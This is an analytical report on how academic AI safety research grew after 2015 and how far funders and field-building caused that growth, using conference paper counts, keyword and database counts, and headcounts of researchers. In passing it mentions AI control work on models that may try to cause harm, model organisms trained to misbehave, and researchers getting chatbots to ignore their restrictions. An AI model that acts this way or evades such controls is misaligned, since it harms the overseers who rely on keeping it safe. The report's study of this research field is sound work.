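# The growth of academic work on AI safety since 2015, and how much of it funders and field-building caused

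## The field in 2015 and what it would mean to attribute its growth

AI safety is research into preventing artificial intelligence systems from doing harm, whether through accident, misuse, or the pursuit of goals their designers did not intend. People worried about machines escaping human control long before the field existed. The first institutes for studying these worries opened in the 2000s, but universities, companies and governments began paying more than a few people to work on them only after 2015. Around then, a few philanthropists and organisers set out to enlarge the field with grants, conferences and fellowships, and later with courses and new research centres. Such spending is called field-building.

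Published research on AI safety has grown many times over since 2015. It is hard to say how much of that growth the field-builders caused, partly because the total varies widely between two meanings of "AI safety", and partly because several other plausible causes emerged in the same years.

### A handful of small institutes

*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which the funder Open Philanthropy published in August 2015 while deciding how far to enter the area, lists five organisations. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford each ran on roughly a million dollars a year. The other three, in Cambridge, Boston and Stanford, were too new to have a budget figure. FHI and two of the newcomers worked on threats to humanity in general, including AI. According to AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the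 AI safety field* (2017), FHI and MIRI did almost all the AI safety work in 2014, for $1.75 million between them.

Very little of this looked like academic computer science. MIRI's agenda relied on mathematics, formal logic and philosophy, while FHI worked mostly on broad questions of strategy. Campos and Schiff report in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that only a minority of the people at either had a background in technical AI research. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence: The Philanthropic Opportunity* (2016), Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy, which he helped to lead, would make the subject a priority. He saw little overlap between these organisations and mainstream machine learning, and little reward in that field's culture for taking up the topic. Most of the organisations had ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries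 to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. Apart from Elon Musk, he knew of no private funder working on the problem at a large scale.

"Almost nothing" describes only the work that people did explicitly as AI safety, and there was more related work outside it. Open Philanthropy was looking for neglected causes, and both it and AI Impacts defined the field by what the work was intended to do. AI Impacts counted organisations that explicitly worked to reduce existential risk from superintelligent machines. It left out mainstream computer science on verification and control because the relevance and budgets of that work were too hard to assess.

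In 2015, after a conference in Puerto Rico that January, the Future of Life Institute invited research proposals and received more than 300 applications asking for nearly $100 million. A subject with hardly any academics would not produce that many applications within months unless many academics already had relevant ideas or work. They may have wanted to do this research and lacked only the money, or they may have redescribed what they were already doing. The number of applications is consistent with both explanations, which have very different implications for what the money bought.

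### Two senses of "AI safety"

In the narrow sense, AI safety is research on aligning, interpreting, testing or securing highly capable AI systems to guard against misalignment, misuse and loss of control. Aligning a system means making it behave as people intend, and interpreting it means working out what goes on inside it. The broad sense also includes robustness, fairness, explainability, privacy and related concerns, including those of ordinary systems.

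A paper on keeping an image classifier accurate when some of its training labels are wrong can count as AI safety in the broad sense. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) searched two large databases for AI papers with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align", and reviewed the 383 that remained after screening. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, including noisy labels. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used a definition close to the narrow one and had a language model assign each conference paper to a single class. The noisy-labels paper would go in a separate class, for the reliability and explanation of narrow or deployed models, and would not count towards the safety total.

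Researchers still disagree about which sense is right. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad conception, on which a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. The paper shows that many safety researchers endorse a similar definition when asked, but in practice treat the field as being about catastrophes from future systems, which leaves out bias and privacy. Its argument is about what the field ought to be. One can accept it and still want the narrow count for a study of causes, since the narrow field is roughly the one the field-builders were trying to enlarge.

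The distinction between AI safety and AI ethics research seems to follow a real social boundary. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that more than four in five collaborations stayed within one field. A combined total therefore includes much work by people whom safety funders never supported and may never have met. The boundary is still unclear in technical research, though. Open Philanthropy's 2015 list of promising topics included robustness to changes of context and better calibration (a system's ability to indicate when it is likely to be wrong), and many machine-learning researchers studied both for their own reasons.

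No authority decides what counts as AI safety research. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls the term a "fuzzy catch-all". ETO's *how we define ai safety tools* explains that the centre's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, had to write its own definition. The choice of definition changes the totals considerably. For 2025, Silva and Oduro classed 6.4% of accepted papers at ten conferences as safety papers, while *Brainrot* (2026), which uses its own list of risk areas and a partly different set of venues, puts the share at about 12%.

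### The actors

A small number of names recur in any account of who built the field.

- Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, grew out of the charity evaluator GiveWell and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025.
- The Future of Life Institute is a Boston nonprofit whose 2015 grant round, mostly with Musk's money, was "the first formal RFP in this field" (a request for proposals), in the words of GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015).
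- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money that comes largely from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype.
- The Long-Term Future Fund makes mostly small grants, many of them to individuals.
- The FTX Future Fund gave away money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX for part of 2022, until the exchange collapsed.
- Training programmes such as MATS pair newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months.
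- Government institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, test advanced models and also pay for outside research.

### The rival causes

Deep learning, the training of large many-layered neural networks, is the most obvious alternative explanation. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) tracks publications in five subfields of AI and finds that growth sped up in all five after 2015, which it attributes to deep learning and the spread of large open datasets. An upturn around 2015 is therefore not unique to safety. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also assume that deep learning explains part of the growth they see from 2016. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. Large language models gave safety researchers concrete systems to experiment on, and Campos and Schiff say the movement went from niche to mainstream in the years after generative AI reached the public.

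AI research as a whole was also expanding. Papers at five leading conferences rose from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024, according to *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026). One of the five did not meet in 2014, so the starting figure is a little low. A topic that kept a constant share of those papers would have grown about tenfold without any dedicated support. The safety share (safety papers as a percentage of all AI papers in the same venues) is therefore usually more informative than the raw count.

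Companies hired safety researchers, and from 2023 governments provided substantial funding. Public attention also rose, first with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in 2014 and far more after ChatGPT. The last rival explanation is relabelling, in which authors describe as AI safety what they would earlier have called robustness or verification. The reverse can also happen. Training models on human feedback was once a safety topic but is now ordinary product engineering, and many papers on it never mention safety.

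Several of these causes are not independent of the philanthropists. Bostrom wrote *Superintelligence* while directing FHI. Campos and Schiff recount that MIRI's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, introduced the founders of the AI company DeepMind to Peter Thiel, then MIRI's lead donor, and that Thiel became the company's first investor. Musk paid for most of the 2015 grant round and also backed OpenAI. Company hiring is therefore a rival explanation for the growth, but it may also be one way early donors contributed to it. Subtracting everything companies did will understate the donors' part, though crediting donors with all of it will overstate that part by much more.

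### Counterfactual, displacement, spillover

Attributing growth to a cause means saying how much of it the cause produced, which requires estimating what would have happened without the grant, programme or event in question. This counterfactual is easy to get wrong. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, points out that if one agent had not acted, the others might have acted differently too. Without a fellowship, for example, the fellow might have started a doctorate and written much the same paper.

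In that case the fellowship partly replaced work that she, or somebody else, would have done anyway. In the post's example with money, a charity pays $1 million for bed nets, and if it hadn't, a government department would have paid $500,000. The charity's effect is its own $1 million, minus the department's $500,000, plus the good done by whatever the department bought instead. AI Impacts suspected something similar in AI safety by 2016, when several researchers left MIRI, FHI and the Future of Life Institute for DeepMind and OpenAI. Spending on the field jumped because companies pay more, but the amount of research may have risen much less.

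Funded work can also displace work that others would have done later. Open Philanthropy raised the concern in 2015 that, because the largest risks were probably decades away, others might do the most important work once the danger was clearer, and early efforts could prove redundant. It went ahead partly because the risks might come sooner and partly because a mature research effort takes years to build. If that concern is even partly right, some of the growth funders caused would have happened later without them. Any estimate of their effect therefore needs to specify a date, because a paper that would have been missing in 2018 without a grant might have had a close substitute by 2024.

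Spillover is work that people without funding would not have done without the funded work, such as a follow-up study by a student who changed her topic after reading a grantee's paper. It makes a list of funded papers understate what the funding did, while displacement makes the list overstate it. The two effects may not cancel out.

### Splitting the credit for one paper

Suppose a physics graduate spends a summer on a training fellowship, where she finds a mentor and a question. She then lives for a year on a research grant and publishes one paper on AI safety. She would have stayed in physics without the fellowship and taken a software job without the grant. The paper would not exist if either were missing, so each gets 100% of the counterfactual credit. The fellowship program and the grantmaker can both truthfully claim the paper in their annual reports, even though their credits sum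 to 200%.

According to the forum post, both claims are correct, but adding them up is a mistake. If neither the fellowship nor the grant had existed, there would be only one fewer paper.

Another remedy is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory. It credits each contributor with the amount they add when contributors join one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

| Order of arrival | Fellowship adds | Grant adds |
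|---|---|---|
| Fellowship, then grant | 0 | 1 paper |
| Grant, then fellowship | 1 paper | 0 |
| Average | ½ | ½ |

Each contributor gets 50%. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) recommends this rule because the shares always add up to the whole, interchangeable contributors get equal shares, and a contributor who never makes a difference gets nothing.

If a second funder had been ready to pay for the same year, the first funder's counterfactual credit would drop to zero, because the paper would have appeared anyway, while the fellowship would keep its 100%. The Shapley shares would be two thirds for the fellowship and one sixth for each funder. If a second fellowship would also have taken her, every counterfactual credit would be zero, even though the paper was written.

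A funder deciding whether to renew the grant should use the counterfactual, which measures what would be lost without it. Somebody dividing credit for a finished result among its contributors should use the Shapley split, because its shares sum to 100%. Each measure goes wrong when used for the other purpose. Sempere describes two donors with $1,000 each who can jointly fund a project worth 15 units or separately fund two projects worth 10 each. If each maximises personal counterfactual impact, they choose the joint project, because each can then claim 15, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. In reply, the forum post describes a $2 contribution that decides whether a billion-dollar project succeeds. A donor entitled to a billionth of the credit would count $1 of benefit, keep the $2, and let the project fail.

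Shapley shares also depend on which contributors are counted. In Sempere's vaccination example, a charity that sends reminders gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government counts as one contributor, and for about 45,000 if it counts as ten agencies. Likewise, counting a mentor, a university and the existence of large language models as necessary contributors to the invented paper reduces the grant's share from a half to a fifth.

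For the field as a whole, the most useful question is how much smaller the literature would be in a given year if none of the field-building had happened and everyone else had been free to react. Even a good answer would not rule out other explanations. If the growth needed both an early core of trained researchers and the arrival of language models, removing either would have prevented most of it, so showing that ChatGPT was necessary would not show that the funders were unnecessary.

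Nobody can observe how the field would have grown without the funders, so the evidence is indirect. It includes counts of papers and people, grant records, funding acknowledgements in papers, histories of the early conferences, and what researchers say influenced them. Comparisons across years, countries and neighbouring fields come closest to testing whether funders caused the growth, and critical studies help check what the funders say about themselves.

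## Counts of publications

AI researchers publish most of their main results at large annual conferences, which list every paper they accept, so anyone can work out what share of the papers are about safety. Two such counts appeared in 2026, both using a narrow definition of safety. Wider counts draw on arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before review, and on databases that also cover journals. All of them show fast growth, but their estimates range from about fourfold to nearly fortyfold over five years.

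### Two counts of conference papers

One count covers all 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 to mid-2026. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper by its title and abstract into one of four classes: safety of frontier systems; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It put 2,328 papers, 4.2% of the total, in the frontier-safety class.

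Silva and Oduro covered ten venues from 2020 to 2025: the same three conferences, AAAI (a general AI conference), three conferences on language processing, and three small ones on ethics and society. Models from the DeepSeek family sorted the 69,290 papers in two rounds. The first round kept doubtful cases and left 3,172 safety candidates. The second, with longer instructions, removed papers in which safety was only a side topic, leaving 2,182.

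| Year | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | Silva and Oduro's ten venues | arXiv keyword count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 of 2,701 (0.3%) | – | – |
| 2020 | 26 of 3,669 (0.7%) | 34 of 6,946 (0.5%) | – |
| 2021 | 31 of 4,674 (0.7%) | – | 351 |
| 2022 | 48 of 4,998 (1.0%) | – | 427 |
| 2023 | 101 of 6,619 (1.5%) | 160 of 10,736 (1.5%) | 890 |
| 2024 | 370 of 8,905 (4.2%) | 580 of 14,513 (4.0%) | 2,191 |
| 2025 | 744 of 12,249 (6.1%) | 1,282 of 20,160 (6.4%) | 3,813 |
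| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 of 11,979 (8.3%) | – | – |

In both counts, more than four fifths of the increase in the safety share between 2020 and 2025 came after 2023. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of safety papers grew by a factor of 3.7 at the three conferences and 3.6 at the ten venues, while the venues grew by about a third. The safety share rose from well under 1% to 1.5% over three years, then by more than two and a half percentage points in one year.

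The two counts agree closely, but they are far from independent. Both used DeepSeek models to sort papers into almost the same four classes, and 59% of the papers in the ten-venue count come from the three conferences that the other count covers. If DeepSeek models tend to misclassify some kind of paper as safety research, both counts probably contain that error.

Silva and Oduro checked their labels against a model from another family, Gemma 4 26B. The two models agreed on whether to keep or drop a paper at screening 98% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is agreement no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They agreed less often, 85% of the time, on whether the concern was more than a side note, and the kappa was only 0.46. One of the two researchers then labelled the papers on which the models had disagreed. The researcher agreed with the study's model in 29 of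 34 cases on the side-note question, but in only 12 of 30 on screening. In the other 18, the study's model had kept papers it should have dropped, which is the kind of mistake the second round is meant to fix.

These checks are better than those in most bibliometric work on AI safety, but they have gaps. The agreement figures pool safety papers with ethics papers. A single person judged the disagreements, and nobody checked for papers that both models misclassified. The larger problem for a study of growth is the starting year, 2020, because the growth rate depends most on that year's total. The screening check used 100 random papers from each class across all six years, so only a handful of its safety papers can have come from 2020.

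### Larger conferences and a larger share

The number of safety papers at a set of venues is the number of papers the venues accept times the share of those papers that are about safety. Its growth factor between two years is therefore the growth factor of accepted papers times the growth factor of the safety share.

| 2020 to 2025 | Growth in safety papers | Growth of the venues | Growth of the safety share |
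|---|---|---|---|
| Three conferences | 28.6 times | 3.3 times | 8.6 times |
| Ten venues | about 38 times | 2.9 times | 13 times |

Two of the ten venues, one on language processing and one on ethics, did not meet in 2020. Leaving them out of the 2025 total lowers venue growth from 2.9 to 2.8.

If the safety share had stayed at its 2020 level, the three conferences would have accepted about 87 safety papers in 2025 instead of 744, and the ten venues about 99 instead of 1,282. So the expansion of AI research cannot by itself explain the growth of narrow safety research at these conferences. A general loosening of standards cannot explain it either, since acceptance rates at the three conferences stayed between 20% and 30%.

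If the three conferences had stayed at their 2020 size while the safety share rose as it did, they would have accepted about 223 safety papers in 2025. The annual total rose by 718 papers, of which venue growth alone accounts for 61 and the higher share alone for 197. The other 460 required both, so there is no single right way to divide the growth between the two factors, as with the paper that needed both a fellowship and a grant.

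The decomposition also does not show why the share rose. Grants, company hiring, the arrival of language models and a change in reviewers' tastes would all show up in the same factor. Language models raised the share of many topics at once, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that articles about them grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. About 600 of the 2,328 papers at the three conferences have a traceable link to a safety organisation or funder, but the counts do not show how much those organisations and funders influenced the rest.

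The rise of about six percentage points in the safety share is a safer figure to quote than the thirteenfold increase, because it stays about the same under looser sorting. According to Silva and Oduro, the share of papers that passed only the screening round is about 1.5 to 2 percentage points above the final share in every year. They reasonably conclude that the upward trend does not depend on how strict the sorting is. The multiple does, because adding the same amount to a small share and a large one reduces the ratio between them. On the looser count, the safety share would have gone from roughly 2% to roughly 8%, an increase of about four times instead of thirteen. Thirteen is probably nearer the truth, since the looser count includes many papers that do not belong, but it depends on the side-note judgement, which is the weakest label in the study.

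### Keyword and database counts

The arXiv count in the table comes from a single search of titles and abstracts for many phrases specific to AI safety, with each paper counted once. It grew nearly elevenfold, from 351 papers in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025. The three-conference count grew 24-fold over the same period, possibly because part of the safety literature was already on arXiv in 2021 and reached the main conferences later. The arXiv count also more than doubled in 2023, a year before the big jump at the conferences, which fits the delay between posting a paper and presenting it. Nobody has divided this series by the total number of AI papers on arXiv, so it doesn't show what share of them are about safety.

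Counting each paper only once matters because adding up separate searches for topics such as interpretability, red-teaming and oversight would count a paper on two of them twice. The total would then grow faster than the literature as a larger share of papers combined topics.

ETO's count is much broader. It covers research that helps AI systems do their intended job "with minimal adverse side effects when deployed in real-world conditions", including work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias and cooperation between people and machines. It includes journal articles and preprints as well as conference papers. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, only about 2% of all AI research. Annual output rose 312% over that period.

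The definition is broad, but it leaves out some work that field-builders paid for. It usually excludes research agendas, and it is less likely to include policy papers or papers that mainly reframe a problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), one of the field's best-known papers, is largely a research agenda.

To apply the definition, ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand and used them to build an automatic classifier. According to ETO's *Documentation*, about 73% of the articles the classifier flagged in testing were safety articles by the human labels, and it found about 80% of the articles that people had labelled as safety. The humans were not much more consistent, as a second person who labelled 256 of the articles agreed with the first on 75% of them. Accuracy on the full collection may be lower, because ETO chose the test articles partly from places where safety work was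 likely to turn up. Only about 2% of the full collection is safety work, so the classifier has many more chances to flag an article wrongly.

ETO built its safety classifier from 83 rules of thumb, some of which used the year of publication. If a later date made a safety label more likely, some of the measured growth could come from the classifier. ETO does not say how much weight these rules carried, and it describes all its safety figures as estimates.

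The latest edition covers 2019 to 2024 and breaks the articles down by country. An article counts once for each country where at least one of its authors is affiliated with an institution.

| Country | Growth, 2019–2024 | Articles over the six years | Citations per article | Share of all safety articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,481% | 2,327 | 13.0 | 4% |
| China | 365% | 6,772 | 35.5 | 12% |
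| Germany | 139% | 2,588 | 32.3 | 5% |
| Canada | 137% | 1,486 | 39.8 | 3% |
| United Kingdom | 119% | 2,471 | 37.8 | 4% |
| United States | 66% | 11,829 | 48.1 | 21% |

Of the ten countries that ETO ranks by output, the United States had the slowest growth, and output more than doubled in each of the other nine. India's percentage growth is so large mainly because it started with few articles. If both countries grew at a steady rate, India went from about 65 articles in 2019 to about 1,000 in 2024, and the United States from about 1,500 to about 2,500. Annual output would then have risen by roughly a thousand articles in each country, though India's percentage growth was more than twenty times as high. China's figures need particular care because the Almanac, the ETO tool that publishes them, covers only articles with an English title or abstract, according to its *Documentation*.

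The figures in ETO's three editions can't be joined into one long series, as the American totals show. In ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, 40% of about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022 had American authors, or roughly 12,000. In the next edition, for 2018 to 2023, the share was 30% of about 45,000, or roughly 13,500. The latest edition gives 11,829. Moving the window forward by a year replaces an early year with a later one, so the total should rise for a country whose output is growing, but it fell by more than a tenth between the last two editions.

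The database behind these figures changed between editions. ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes how its staff rebuilt the records of authors' institutions and removed Web of Science, a commercial index, which cut the number of publications by about 7%. ETO found that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields, but that corrected affiliations had lowered some counts. The fall in the American share from 40% to 21% across the three editions is therefore at least partly a correction to the data. Growth rates are usable when calculated within a single edition, but figures from different editions are not comparable.

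### The years from 2015 to 2019

No count gives the share of papers on AI safety, narrowly defined, for each year from 2015 to 2018, the first years of field-building. The three-conference series starts in 2019, with nine papers.

In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic made one of the first attempts to measure the field. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for topics such as explainability, adversarial robustness, fairness, value alignment and AI policy, and adjusted the search terms until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They found a clear increase in publications after 2015, with explainability contributing most. There were almost no policy papers until 2018. Work on value alignment and safe exploration (keeping a system from doing damage while it learns by trial and error) was growing, but from a much lower level.

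Juric and colleagues present their results mostly as charts without yearly figures, and they don't compare them with the growth of AI research in general. Their searches also picked up work far from what MIRI or Open Philanthropy meant by AI safety. The journal with the most technical articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and common keywords included decision trees, fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms. Juric and colleagues list the rising number of publishing outlets as a possible source of bias. The study is therefore evidence that broad safety research grew after 2015, but it can't show how much of that growth was particular to safety.

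A 2022 CSET study of the same period grouped papers that cite one another. It found eight groups, containing 15,197 papers in total, that dealt largely with robustness, interpretability or teaching machines their goals from human behaviour. Work on robustness was almost absent before 2014, grew slowly from 2015 and grew much faster from around 2017. Work on interpretability grew quickly in the second half of the decade. Work on learning goals from people grew more steadily, since robotics researchers had been doing it for years. The eight groups made up less than 1% of AI research. Revisions are also a problem here, because a database update in August 2021 dissolved the groups before the study came out, and readers can look up only the nearest equivalents.

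The best narrow figures before 2021 come from *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which Riedel and Deibel compiled by hand. It covers research on transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society on a very large scale. They found 92 technical papers for 2019 and 82 for 2020, excluding blog posts. The totals from organisations with an explicit safety focus were 73 and 50. They could not explain the drop. The pandemic may have played a part, recent papers may not have reached them yet, and some researchers may have moved to blogging.

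Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it, and excluded papers that somebody would probably have written anyway. This is a sensible way to find the core of the field, but it builds a judgement about causes into the count, so the count cannot be used as evidence that this concern produced the papers.

They found 92 technical papers in 2019, when the three big conferences accepted only nine that qualified as safety. The definitions differ, so subtracting one count from the other would be misleading, but much of the early field was evidently publishing elsewhere. Some of the later growth at the conferences may therefore come from researchers moving their work to more prestigious venues, rather than from an increase in research. That would still be an achievement for field-builders who wanted academic respectability.

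### Why the totals differ

Much of the disagreement comes from definitions, and similar totals can cover very different papers. Roytburg and Miller began with 102,329 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, selected those containing any of 114 safety or 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model do the rest of the screening. This left 2,874 papers that were purely about safety by their keyword score. Silva and Oduro's count of 2,182 is fairly close, given the different venues. But when Silva and Oduro matched the two sets of papers, only 27% of those that Roytburg and Miller had called safety were in Silva and Oduro's safety class, while 31% were in their reliability class and 32% in general machine learning. The two teams agreed much more on ethics, at 81%.

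This difference is serious for a study of what funders caused. Someone who looked for grants behind one list of about 2,000 to 3,000 papers could get a quite different result from someone who used the other list.

Search words also distort counts because their meaning and popularity change. "Alignment" may refer to human values or to lining up two medical images. When the compiler of the arXiv data removed the bare word "interpretability" from one search and kept more specific terms, the count fell severalfold, because the word had matched a large share of ordinary machine learning papers. New names cause earlier work to be undercounted. A search for "agent foundations", the mathematical study of idealised agents that MIRI pursued, finds almost nothing before 2024, although the research is much older.

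Such choices change growth figures most when the starting count is small. The three-conference count had 26 safety papers in 2020. Ten more that year would make growth to 2025 21-fold, and ten fewer would make it 47-fold, while ten more or fewer in 2025 would hardly matter. The choice of years has a similar effect. The annual number rose 111-fold from 2019 to the incomplete 2026, and about sevenfold from 2023 to 2025. Both figures are correct, but the larger one starts from nine papers and will mislead most readers if quoted without that number.

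### Relabelling

If relabelling were the main cause of the growth, much of the new literature would be old research presented as safety work. A good test would be to track neighbouring classes over time, since reliability's share of papers should fall if those papers were being relabelled as safety. Silva and Oduro's labels could be used for that test. Silva and Oduro do report the trend for ethics, which stayed between about 5% and 7% of accepted papers while safety grew, so safety did not grow by absorbing ethics.

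Conference counts, though, use a language model to classify papers as safety work, and its classifications need not match the author's wording. Papers can be classified differently because their subject changes. Three topics illustrate this.

Adversarial robustness research studies inputs designed to make a system fail. Under Silva and Oduro's rules, an attack on a narrow image classifier belongs to reliability and an attack on a large language model belongs to safety. A researcher who spent 2019 fooling image classifiers and 2024 getting chatbots to ignore their restrictions would therefore enter the count without changing field or label. Many researchers could have followed this path. CSET's largest group contained 4,406 papers, nearly all on adversarial examples, at a time when the narrow counts had a few dozen safety papers a year. How many of these researchers moved to language models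 is unknown. Those who did would count as growth in safety research, and in a sense they are, but a funder who wanted more researchers would only have got existing ones to study a different kind of model.

Interpretability papers raise a different problem, because many of their authors may not think of themselves as safety researchers. Silva and Oduro count as safety research work that gives general insight into how models represent things or reason, even when it studies toy models. Interpretability is their largest topic, with 761 of the 2,182 papers, and only 2% of its abstracts mention harm to people. Curiosity or regulation can also motivate this work. CSET suggested that Europe's 2016 data-protection law, with its possible right to an explanation, had encouraged such research. Authors who never use the word "safety" cannot be relabelling their work as safety research, but the classifier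 may be labelling it that way.

Classifiers categorize papers inconsistently when numbers are small. In the three-conference count, adversarial robustness was the largest safety topic from 2020 to 2022, but in the ten-venue count, more than half of the safety papers in 2020 were about understanding models. The two counts included many of the same papers, but their classifiers categorized them differently.

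Research related to safety can also go uncounted, the reverse of relabelling. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. An arXiv search for RLHF and closely related methods returns 25 papers from 2021 and 1,777 from 2025. Silva and Oduro's narrower count, which requires safety to be at least an equal goal of the paper, includes 398 papers on alignment training of every kind over six years. It leaves out most RLHF research because that research aims at better products. If early safety grants helped develop the method, the later papers are a spillover from those grants that the narrower count misses.

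The ten-venue count puts a rough limit on how much relabelling could matter. A set of related topics that includes red-teaming, robustness, alignment training and testing for dangerous abilities grew from 18% of safety papers in 2020 (about six papers) to 60% in 2025 (about 770). Even if all of these were relabelled older work, which is far too harsh an assumption, the remaining papers grew from 28 to about 510, and their share of accepted papers rose about sixfold. Excluding interpretability as well leaves nine papers in 2020 and fewer than a hundred in 2025, with their share rising nearly fourfold. Nine papers is a poor base for any conclusion, but relabelling would have to extend well beyond these topics to account for all the growth.

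ETO's count uses a broad definition of safety that already includes robustness, so relabelling a "robustness" paper as "AI safety" cannot raise the total. That total still rose fourfold from 2018 to 2023. But safety in this broad sense made up about 2% of AI research both in the edition for 2017 to 2022 and in the one after it. Rounding could hide a real change, and the two editions are not strictly comparable, but there is no sign in the broad data of anything close to the eightfold or thirteenfold rise in share at the conferences. The evidence for a large rise in share therefore covers only narrow safety research at leading conferences, not the broad field.

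### What the counts leave out

Both conference counts cover only the main programme, so they leave out workshops, where new topics are often first presented. Silva and Oduro also leave out the separate tracks for datasets and benchmarks, where one would expect to find tests of dangerous abilities. Only the arXiv and ETO figures include preprints that never reach a conference. None of the counts has good coverage of forum posts or of reports that companies publish on their own websites.

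The counts miss some areas of the field more than others. AI control, which looks for ways to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm, accounts for nine of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences. Model organisms, models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study the result, account for five. Both topics are close to the central worries of the people who built the field, and much of the research on them appears outside these conferences. Juric and colleagues noted that MIRI had stopped publishing most of its work. In ETO's ranking of companies by number of safety articles, the engineering firm Robert Bosch is eighth, while OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten.

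Omissions can even reverse a trend. Riedel and Deibel's technical total fell from 92 to 82 between 2019 and 2020, but with blog posts included it rose from 125 to 161. They warn that a typical post contains less research than a typical paper and that their coverage of posts was haphazard. A conference count would also rise if researchers simply began writing papers about the kind of work they had previously posted on a forum.

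In a count of publications, a minor variation on a known method weighs as much as the paper that founded a subfield. Citations are the usual way to correct for this, and safety research does well by that measure. ETO found that AI safety articles from 2018 to 2023 were cited 28 times on average, compared with 16 times for AI articles in general. But articles collect citations as they age, which puts countries with many recent articles, such as India, at a disadvantage. Citation counts also favor topics that many people work on. Riedel and Deibel think citations measure, at best, how much discussion a paper has attracted, and are a poor guide to its importance.

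## Counts of researchers and organisations

Field-builders mostly pay for people and institutions, so headcounts should reflect what their money bought better than paper counts do. But headcounts are much rougher, because nobody keeps a register of AI safety researchers. The most detailed figures come from Stephen McAleese, who has twice listed the field's organisations and estimated how many people at each work on safety.

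### How McAleese built the estimates

McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) defines AI safety as work to reduce existential risk from advanced AI, which is close to the narrow sense. McAleese estimated the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs) at each organisation, a unit in which two half-time researchers count as one. The best evidence was an organisation's staff page, followed by what people who worked there told him, authorship of papers and posts, and LinkedIn.

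McAleese's totals were 277 technical researchers and 86 people in governance, policy and other non-technical work, which he rounded to 300 and 100. Other estimates of technical researchers that year ran from 100 to 200. His range for the technical total was 99 to 558, which he got by adding up the lowest and then the highest plausible figure for every organisation. This method assumes that all the guesses could be wrong in the same direction at once, so it probably exaggerates the error from individual guesses. However, the range does not allow for organisations he had never heard of.

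McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), the latest edition, repeated the exercise that September. He used an AI research tool to find organisations and then looked at their websites himself. He counted 620 technical FTEs, which he later corrected to 604, and about 500 non-technical FTEs.

He then fitted curves to the yearly totals from 2010 onwards. An exponential curve fitted the technical totals best, with organisations growing by 24% a year and FTEs by 21%. Non-technical FTEs grew fairly linearly, though growth sped up around 2023. His 2022 model had predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, which was about a fifth too low.

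### The years nobody counted

McAleese counted staff in only two years, 2022 and 2025. He estimated the other years from each organisation's founding date and its size at the time of the count. For the 2022 count, he assumed staff had grown from zero at a constant rate. For the 2025 count, he assumed every organisation had always been its 2025 size, which gives DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded.

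One commenter recalled at most 30 people doing this work in 2015, and McAleese agreed that his new figure of about 50 was too high. Another noticed that his estimate for 2016 had risen from under 50 to over 100, and argued that if each new list included people who had already been working on safety for years, the present total may also be too low. The true total could be 50% higher or even double, the second commenter said. McAleese replied that he had both lengthened the list and changed the assumption about staff. Applying each assumption to each list separates the two effects.

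| Technical FTEs in 2015 | 2022 list | 2025 list |
|---|---|---|
| Staff grew steadily from zero | 22 | 22 |
| Staff constant since founding | 45 | 56 |

Nearly all of the revision for 2015 comes from the assumption. The 2025 total may well be too low, but the revisions are poor evidence of that.

The estimate of growth over the decade is just as sensitive to assumptions. The same 2025 list implies that technical staff has grown 11-fold since 2015 if organisations never changed size, and 27-fold if they grew steadily. The larger figure is probably nearer the truth, since it fits the commenter's memory better and DeepMind did not start with a safety team of 30. The fitted growth rate of 21% a year is too low for the same reason. It is also too unreliable to support one commenter's inference that safety research was growing more slowly than research on making AI more capable, which was guessed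 to be growing 30–40% a year.

### New organisations and longer lists

Between the two actual counts, technical FTEs roughly doubled. Matching the names on the lists shows where the increase came from.

| Technical FTEs | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations named in 2022 | 197 | about 220 |
| Organisations founded in 2023 or later | – | about 240 |
| Older organisations not named in 2022 | – | about 140 |
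| Independent researchers, students and others | 80 | no entry |

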